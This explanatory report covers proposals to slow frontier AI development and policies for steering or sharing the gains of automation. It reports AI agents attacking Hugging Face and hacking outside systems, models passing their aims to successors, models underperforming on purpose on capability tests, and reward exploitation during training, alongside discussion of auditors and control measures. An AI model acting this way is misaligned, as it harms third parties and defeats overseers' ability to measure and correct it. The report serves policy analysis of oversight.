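Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would try to do. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, though it assumes only that agents become more capable and keep the same faults.

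Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. His plan has three parts, which governments and companies need not complete in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

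One proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Some of this coordination would need government help because it may conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to sell it.

To coordinate globally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

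The later steps depend on the evaluators, because a limit on the rate of progress does little if nobody outside a company can see how fast the company is progressing. But giving evaluators employee-like access does not guarantee that the public learns what they find, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight at all. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes how AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator with full access could therefore still miss a dangerous ability.

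### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Michael Parekh's summary, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), lists the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
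- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training inside the company.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company whose models reached set levels of capability could not train or deploy them further without matching gains in safety and security.

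The waiting period would limit the speed of AI development. The law would set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors with no person involved, but AI has for years helped Anthropic with routine jobs such as filtering data. The waiting period is meant to separate these two uses without banning AI from research altogether.

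Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure. Amodei replies that even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

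The length of the wait matters because older models remain available during it. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 76 of those days. With a 60-day wait, they can use it for 30 days, and with a 90-day wait, they always work with the previous model. So Anthropic's rule would leave the feedback loop running most of the time, while the proposed law could keep research about one model behind.

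Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total if Anthropic is six generations of models away from one it could no longer stop. He compares Amodei's proposal to slowing down slightly while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

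The estimate of 84 days is generous because Häggström assumes that research stops during each wait. His count of six generations is a guess, which he thinks may be too high. But by the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against what Anthropic has done alone than against what Amodei would require of everyone.

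Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said it gave staff time to improve security and would continue if he was not satisfied by January. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Parekh, it moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. Parekh said it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

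A six-week delay is a significant disadvantage in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic can end them when it likes.

A law would also have to define some terms that a voluntary rule can leave to the company's judgement. The wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. The exemption for safety work creates another loophole, because research on supervising a model often leads to ways of making it more useful.

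### Other ways to set the pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, spent about a week after the July statement working out how the US government could slow the country's AI companies. Its *How to pace the US frontier* presents four options, which the group calls tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

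A milder version would restrict how a company divides its compute. The company might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It would still earn money from most of its chips. To stop it from passing off capability research as safety work, auditors would make it publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If it used those chips to find a better training method, it would be paying for a discovery that its competitors could also use. But publication could also discourage useful safety work on a company's best models, since the results might reveal how it builds them. The group therefore suggests starting the safety share at 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

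Another option resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, its researchers would be using a model three behind the newest. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it to build the next, reversing the usual order. The rule would also slow progress most when AI was contributing most to research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little. Auditors would have to inspect how staff used each model and decide what counted as AI research.

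The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could move faster if it found a safer design, and would have to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. A simple speed limit gives companies no particular reason to look for safer designs or to withdraw such a model.

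The 1% figure comes from a worked example. The group supposes that racing from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of takeover. It also supposes that regulation could cut that chance to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk each month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

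The group calls the limit "enormously high", and a supporter of a halt could reasonably take the example as an argument for stopping. The method also depends heavily on the assessors, since nobody has measured a monthly risk of AI takeover, and companies would press for low estimates. The group admits that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of compute.

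The group is more confident about when to begin. It would strictly limit the pace of development once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would impose the limits now, and all want trials to begin immediately, because a government that has never audited a company's compute would probably do it badly in an emergency.

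### Limiting capability by perplexity

OpenAI proposes to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

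Such a plan needs a measure that every company accepts. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits would be based only partly on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

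To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

Suppose a text has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would score 2. Real tests use word fragments and much longer texts. Because lower scores are better, a limit on capability would be an agreed minimum perplexity. No company could train a model that scored below it until the company had shown that its safeguards were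 good enough.

Prediction is an attractive measure because it improves smoothly as models grow, and a tester can measure it before anyone has turned the model into a product. An ordinary exam can't distinguish between models once they all get full marks. But a prediction score has no obvious meaning in human terms. A regulator couldn't tell from the scores what a model with a perplexity of 2 can do that a model with a perplexity of 4 cannot, so somebody would still have to decide which scores are dangerous.

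Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but raised three objections. One is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This can make the model far better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text.

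Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A company under a limit would want its model to look weaker than it is, whereas the worry with most AI tests is that companies will make their models look stronger. It is much easier to make a model predict badly than well.

The remaining objection is that if a rule limits pretraining but not reinforcement learning, companies will put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. That could make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning is the stage in which models learn to exploit the way developers score them.

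These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, but Pachocki did not quite propose that. A regulator could combine perplexity with other evidence. The AI Futures Project would use an index that merges many tests, some kept secret from the companies. A model could also underperform on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by searching the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Either measure would therefore need evaluators inside the company.

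### Promises and bills

The US government has so far responded mainly by accepting promises from the companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

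None of the layers limits the pace of development, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

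The objection to self-policing is that a company has a strong financial reason to judge its own conduct leniently. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord requires may find a problem but lack the power to stop the work. An outside auditor helps only if the company must act on the findings.

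Amodei's answer is that good practice spreads through competition. In the November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The accord is some evidence for this, since it included outside auditors less than three weeks after Amodei called for embedded ones. But an auditor who checks a company's controls may have much less access than an embedded evaluator. And a practice that makes a company lose its lead, such as a long waiting period, is much less likely to spread this way than one that helps it hire.

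Some legislators want binding rules. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" and called for a mutually agreed framework (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer had already backed the July statement and asked for mandatory rules on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

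By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

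For pacing, what matters is whether the government could limit how fast capability grows or could only keep a particular model off the market.

| Proposal | Power over a particular model | Power over the pace | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Could block a dangerous model | None | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | None | Keeps stronger ones |
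| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Could block a dangerous model | Could require limits on how fast capability grows | Keeps stronger ones |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Could block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | None | Overrides some |
| Amodei's November principles | Could block release or internal training | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Keeps stronger ones |

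Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government set the pace of frontier development. It would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, those measures would come too late to address the danger he fears most.

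A power to block releases slows a company somewhat, because the company can't use revenue from a blocked model to fund the next one. But it could still use the model in its own research. A developer waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act might have even more reason to do so, since its best system would otherwise go unused.

Anthropic's position changed considerably in six weeks. Under the October draft, the government would have had to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Anthropic then said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The November principles would let officials or licensed testers stop training inside the company. However, an outline in an essay commits the company to less than a bill does, and its position will be clearer when Congress votes and its lobbyists support one version or the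 other.

### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Any agreement to slow down also affects competition. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller competitor may hear that as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

The danger of collusion is greatest if the government exempts a few companies from antitrust law. Companies that meet to agree on when to train their next models will learn about each other's plans, and could use the same meetings to keep prices up or delay products that customers want. They could also write safety standards that only they can afford to meet. The risk of prosecution now deters such deals, but it also deters good-faith agreements on safety. Anthropic has therefore asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law already allows.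 Such guidance would be safer than a general exemption, because a company that went beyond it could still face prosecution.

A law that sets the pace directly would need no waiver, since companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Its effect on smaller companies depends on the kind of limit. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders and lets others catch up. Fixed shares of compute are less favourable to newcomers. If every company may use 5% of its chips to improve its models, one with a million chips can use 50,000 and one with 100,000 can use 5,000, so the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. A newcomer with few customers may also struggle to find outside work for 70% of its chips.

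Exempting companies below the frontier would make it easier for them to catch up, but it would also weaken the limit. An exempt company could develop AI at full speed until it reached the frontier, and it might then have less experience than the leaders in controlling such powerful systems. Preventing this would require applying the rules before the company caught up, when they would do the most to keep it behind.

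## Redirect automation toward work that complements people

A slower pace would give workers more time to adjust, but companies could still use that time to build machines to replace them. Supporters of steering want to change what companies build. They see the direction of technology as a choice, and they think companies too often replace people when tools that made human work more valuable would do more good. Taxes, research grants, public purchasing and employees' rights all affect that choice.

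### Google Maps and driverless taxis

The economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University illustrate the choice with two Alphabet products that make it easier to cross a city. In slides for their paper *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) credit Google Maps, which lets people who don't know the streets work as drivers, with enabling millions to earn income that way. They warn that Waymo's taxis, which need no driver, threaten to put millions out of their jobs.

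Navigation software did not benefit every driver, though. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, a rise of 170%, although their main text gives it as around 60%. Over that period, these drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Ride-hailing apps had removed the need to know the city or hold a taxi medallion, so newcomers found work, while experienced drivers' knowledge lost its value.

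Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as a pro-worker technology. In an earlier version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) also accept that it seems to have lowered drivers' pay. Anyone who wants to steer technology in favour of workers must decide which workers to help.

### The planner's problem

In the current version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would favour. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the planner could move money between people at no cost, it would choose the technology that produced the most and then share the proceeds. Competitive companies would choose the same technology, so the planner would have no reason to steer innovation.

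The two choices differ when the planner cannot redistribute income. People then live on what their labour and capital earn, and the technology in use determines those earnings. The planner would give up some output to use a technology that raised poorer people's earnings.

The 2021 version sets this out in symbols. Output is *F*(*ℓ*; *A*), where *ℓ* lists the labour and capital in the economy and *A* describes the technology. Competition pays each unit of labour or capital what one more unit would add to output, written *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>. Companies adjust the technology until no further change would raise output:

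*F*<sub>A</sub> = 0

A person *i* who owns the labour and capital *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> has an income of *c*<sub>i</sub> = *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> · *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>. The planner chooses *A* to maximise total welfare,

*W* = Σ *θ*<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>(*c*<sub>i</sub>)

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the benefit the person gets from income and *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the planner gives that person. At the planner's best choice,

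Σ *θ*<sub>i</sub> *u*′<sub>i</sub>(*c*<sub>i</sub>) · *F*<sub>ℓA</sub> · *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> = 0

Here *F*<sub>ℓA</sub> is the effect of a change in technology on the pay of each kind of labour and capital, and *u*′<sub>i</sub> is how much an extra dollar is worth to person *i*. The planner stops changing the technology when the gains to some people equal the losses to others, with each person's gain or loss weighted by *u*′<sub>i</sub>.

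A tax could lead companies to the same choice. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) write the right tax on a technology as

*τ* = −*F*<sub>ℓA</sub> · Cov(*u*′<sub>i</sub>, *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>)

The covariance measures whether the people who supply a kind of labour or capital tend to be those who most need the money. It is positive for low-paid labour, so a technology that lowers low-paid workers' wages is taxed and one that raises them is subsidised.

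Three properties make an innovation good for workers in this model. The most important is complementarity, meaning that the innovation raises the value of an extra hour of human work. The second is labour's share, because growth in an industry that spends most of its revenue on wages creates more demand for workers than growth in one that spends it on machines. The third is the relative income of the people affected, because a tool that raises cleaners' wages does more for welfare than one that adds the same amount to surgeons' pay.

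### An innovation that raises output and lowers wages

Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the model to automation. Machines do a fraction *A* of all tasks and people do the rest. With *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, output is

*F* = (*K*/*A*)<sup>*A*</sup> × (*L*/(1 − *A*))<sup>1−*A*</sup>

Owners of capital receive the fraction *A* of output, and workers receive the rest. Suppose *K* is 0.4, *L* is 0.6, and the highest possible output is 100.

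| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 40% | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

In this model, automating the extra tasks raises output by 2.2% and cuts wages by 12.4%. Everyone stays employed, but the same workers crowd into fewer tasks, so an extra hour of work adds less output and employers pay less for it.

Companies would automate 40% of tasks, because that share maximizes output. The planner's choice depends on how much weight it gives workers and capital owners. If it gave workers 80% of the weight and capital owners 20%, and valued a 1% rise in income equally for rich and poor, it would stop at about 30%.

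A government that could redistribute cheaply would do better to let companies automate. Capital owners gain 10.6 and workers lose 8.5, so the government could compensate the workers in full and still leave the owners 2.1 better off. But taxes and benefits cost money to administer, and people change their behaviour to avoid taxes or qualify for benefits. If more than about a fifth of the money were lost this way, even the owners' entire gain would not fully compensate the workers.

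This is why steering matters more when safety nets are weak. In the 2025 version, the planner gives up output until the amount lost equals what it saves on costly transfers. If transfers cost nothing at the margin, it gives up no output.

Some economists would therefore rather improve the transfers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models redistribution among groups of workers according to what each gains or loses from AI, and finds schemes that would not harm growth. If governments could carry out such schemes accurately, they would have much less reason to hold back a productive technology.

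### The threshold where redistribution does better

Korinek and Stiglitz then suppose that machines gradually reduce the value of human work. At first this strengthens the case for steering, because workers become poorer, the transfers they need become larger and more costly, and each dollar that a better technology adds to their wages does more good.

But steering helps workers only by raising their wages, so it helps less as wages fall. A technology that raises pay by 10% adds $5,000 a year for someone who earns $50,000 but only $300 for someone who earns $3,000. Past a critical threshold, this effect outweighs the other effect, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If human labour eventually had no market value, no choice of technology could restore workers' incomes.

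The threshold comes from a model, and economists would have to estimate how close a real economy is to it. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek recommends preparing for both situations. Governments would steer AI towards helping workers now, leaving more time to develop other ways of distributing income, such as public stakes in AI companies.

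Steering would still have a purpose after the threshold, but it would aim more at well-being than productivity. Work can provide identity, status and companionship as well as pay, and Korinek and Stiglitz argue that firms give this too little weight when they choose technology. A planner might prefer a machine that takes over the dullest part of a job to an equally productive one that takes over the most interesting part.

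### AI that supports workers

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, all of MIT, make a related, less mathematical case. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Workers earn high pay for expertise only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

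Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A sensor that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Newcomers gain, experts may lose | Unclear |
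| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

Only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. These technologies have mattered a great deal in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks don't always help the people whose old tasks were automated. After 1980, automation removed a disproportionate amount of factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education.

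Their simplest and most convincing AI example is a tool for food couriers in China with hearing impairments. Couriers there have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put these couriers at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and text to speech. The gap in customer ratings closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments then outperformed the others, as their greater experience would suggest. The tool took over a small task that had kept them from using skills they already had.

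In Acemoglu and colleagues' other examples, the benefit to workers is mostly a prediction. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers needed to write maintenance reports, but the researchers have no data on its effect on wages. They expect demand for engineers and electricians to rise, but acknowledge that the tool could also increase competition by letting more people do the work.

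### Why companies may automate too much

Companies ought to want these tools if they make workers more productive, but Acemoglu and colleagues think there are several obstacles. Leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups design products that those companies might buy. Many AI researchers also see building machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal.

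Employers may choose a less productive method because it weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose one method produces $100 an hour but needs specialists who can demand $60, while a simpler one produces $95 with workers who will accept $50. The company makes $40 an hour from the first and $45 from the second, so it chooses the second even though it produces less. Korinek and Stiglitz derive the same result formally, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

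Competition can also lead companies to automate more than is good even for their owners. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker then spends less, which reduces sales at every firm. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if all ten decided together.

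Not every model supports this redirection. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using AI for a task generates data that make it better at that task. When the economy cannot easily replace one kind of task with another, a planner would move capital towards tasks with little data. In the paper's simulations, this automates work faster than the market does. So theory alone cannot establish that markets automate too much. Acemoglu's estimates in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) suggest that the distortion is substantial in industrial automation and that correcting it could bring sizable benefits, though he calls this evidence only suggestive.

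### Taxes on labour, capital and robots

The American tax system already influences whether companies use people or machines. In *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labour was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, while equipment and software were taxed at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Wages are subject to income and payroll taxes, while companies can quickly deduct the cost of much of their equipment. Congress has since changed the deduction rules, so the gap may be different today.

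Taxing labor more heavily than software can lead a company to automate even when the software costs more before tax. Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 a year and software to do it costs $60,000. If taxes add 30% to the cost of the worker and 5% to that of the software, the company would pay $65,000 for the worker or $63,000 for the software. It buys the software, even though the worker would have used fewer resources.

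Acemoglu and colleagues would tax hiring and training at the same marginal rate as equipment and software. In the example, a 20% tax on both would bring the cost of the worker to $60,000 and the software to $72,000, so the company would keep the worker. But a higher tax on equipment also falls on tools that help workers, including Schneider's assistant. Korinek and Stiglitz favour cutting taxes on labour, which avoids that problem but leaves a budget shortfall. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that, under standard theory, governments raise most of their revenue from taxes on labour and consumption.

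A robot tax is more selective. In Korinek and Stiglitz's version, a robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, so output depends on capital and the sum of human and robot labor, *F*(*K*, *L* + *R*). If a robot can do an hour's work for $15, no employer will pay a person more than $15, even if wages would have been $20 without robots. A $2 tax on each hour of robot work raises the wage to $17. Companies use fewer robots, and the government can give the revenue to workers. If the tax is $5, robots no longer save money and companies stop using them.

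The planner in this model taxes robots only if it gives enough weight to workers, because the tax reduces output. Taxing the people who gain from robots would be more direct, but a government often cannot tell from someone's income whether robots have helped or harmed them. A robot tax can affect wages without that information, but it requires a legal definition of a robot. An industrial arm that replaces a welder would be fairly easy to identify, but the same AI system might both do a clerk's work and help a doctor.

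### Research, purchasing and worker representation

Public research money makes some technologies cheaper to develop. A company that would not pay for ten years of research on how people and AI make decisions together may still build a product from it once a university has done the work. Korinek and Stiglitz propose that funding agencies consider the likely effect on workers when they choose projects. In one of their models, scientists work either on raising productivity in general or on improving machines that do unskilled work. The general research always raises wages, but research on the machines lowers them if the machines are close enough substitutes for people.

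The US government invested a modest sum in AI research between 2022 and 2024, nearly $3 billion a year, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider enough to make a difference. But industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Public money is more likely to influence neglected subjects, such as how to design AI that helps people learn, than the development of frontier models.

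Governments have more influence as customers. Public insurance programmes paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. Hospitals would then know they could recover the cost of employing these nurses, and developers would know that hospitals had a reason to buy tools for them.

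A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't, and the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that subsidies can spread a technology quickly, but officials still have to choose one that helps the staff.

Worker representation gives employees a part in the decision. A works council, a body of elected employees with a say in how a company is run, could object to the $95 method in the earlier example because its members would bear the $10 cut in pay. Employees also know which parts of their work depend on skill. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that could write stories. However, a council represents existing employees. Experienced taxi drivers would probably have voted against ride-hailing, and the newcomers who gained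 from it would have had no vote.

### Can officials tell which technologies help workers?

Joshua Gans, an economist who shares the aim of more equal outcomes, responds to Acemoglu and colleagues in *WTF is pro worker AI*. He writes that he does not know what "pro-worker AI" means and is not sure that anyone does.

Some of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples support him. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, explains how to do each task and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the assistant potentially pro-worker, but not the app, though they guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in intention. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the assistant to control cleaners as closely as Flex controls drivers. An official deciding whether to subsidize either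 product before it reached the market would know even less.

The effect also depends on customer demand. If a tool lets electricians do 20% more work in an hour and customers want only 5% more work, employers need about an eighth fewer hours. If customers want 40% more, employers need about a sixth more hours. The official would have to predict demand as well as understand the tool.

The objection is strongest against robot taxes and subsidies for particular inventions. Equal taxes on labour and capital do not require anyone to classify technologies, and a public hospital only has to judge how a tool works on its own wards. Works councils can respond after a tool has arrived, when its effects are easier to see. Governments also cannot avoid influencing the direction of technology, since a tax code that favours software over staff already does so.

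General-purpose AI is harder to redirect because the same model can help one worker and replace another. A law firm might use it both to help a junior lawyer take on harder cases and to replace a paralegal. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is a different way of using the same technology. Policy would then have to act mainly on how employers use AI, and would have less influence over what frontier companies train.

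The way companies use AI can also change quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them because an automatic system must be nearly flawless, while an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. That argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, but their success rate had doubled since March. A company that bought them as assistants in spring could have handed them many more tasks by autumn.

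Payment rules could slow that change in hospitals and schools. Medicare could pay for a nurse who uses AI but not for AI alone, which would give hospitals a reason to keep the nurse even after the software could do the job. If the nurse no longer improved care, though, taxpayers would be paying only to preserve the job, and giving the nurse the money directly might cost no more.

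## Let automation proceed and share what it produces

Supporters of this approach want companies to adopt whatever technology produces the most, and governments to use taxes and public programmes to pass part of the gain to those who lose by it. For example, if a hospital automates and no longer needs a nurse, the government could support the nurse directly instead of paying the hospital to keep the nurse on.

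In *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) explain why the winners from innovation could afford to compensate the losers. An innovation changes what people earn even if they had no part in inventing it. Suppose a data-centre developer offers a landowner ten times the old price of a field, while a translator loses half her income to software. Economists call the landowner's gain a quasi-rent. A tax on it could compensate the translator at little cost to the economy, because the tax would not reduce the amount of land available.

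Taxes on work and investment usually slow growth, which is the standard argument against generous redistribution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suspects that powerful AI will weaken this argument. If AI can do most mental work and also build better AI, growth will be fast and hard to stop, and the main problem will be sharing the gains. He would accept some waste in programmes that protect workers because he expects higher productivity to offset it. But if AI displaced many workers and raised output only modestly, the government would have more people to support but little extra output to tax.

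Supporters of sharing the gains argue that slowing AI would delay its benefits for everyone, including patients waiting for a new drug. They also say that steering requires officials to predict which tools will help workers, whereas with redistribution they can compensate people after seeing who has lost income. Redistribution would also still work if wages fell so far that steering could do little to support them. Rep. Sam Liccardo, in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), adds that no amount of regulation will stop AI. He would give employers tax credits for training people to do the jobs it creates.

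### Help that grows with unemployment

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which accompanied Amodei's essay, matches the response to the unemployment rate.

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retraining grants, tax credits for employers who keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, then monthly payments to people who have used them up |
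| Above past peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, possibly with a basic income or a public wealth fund |

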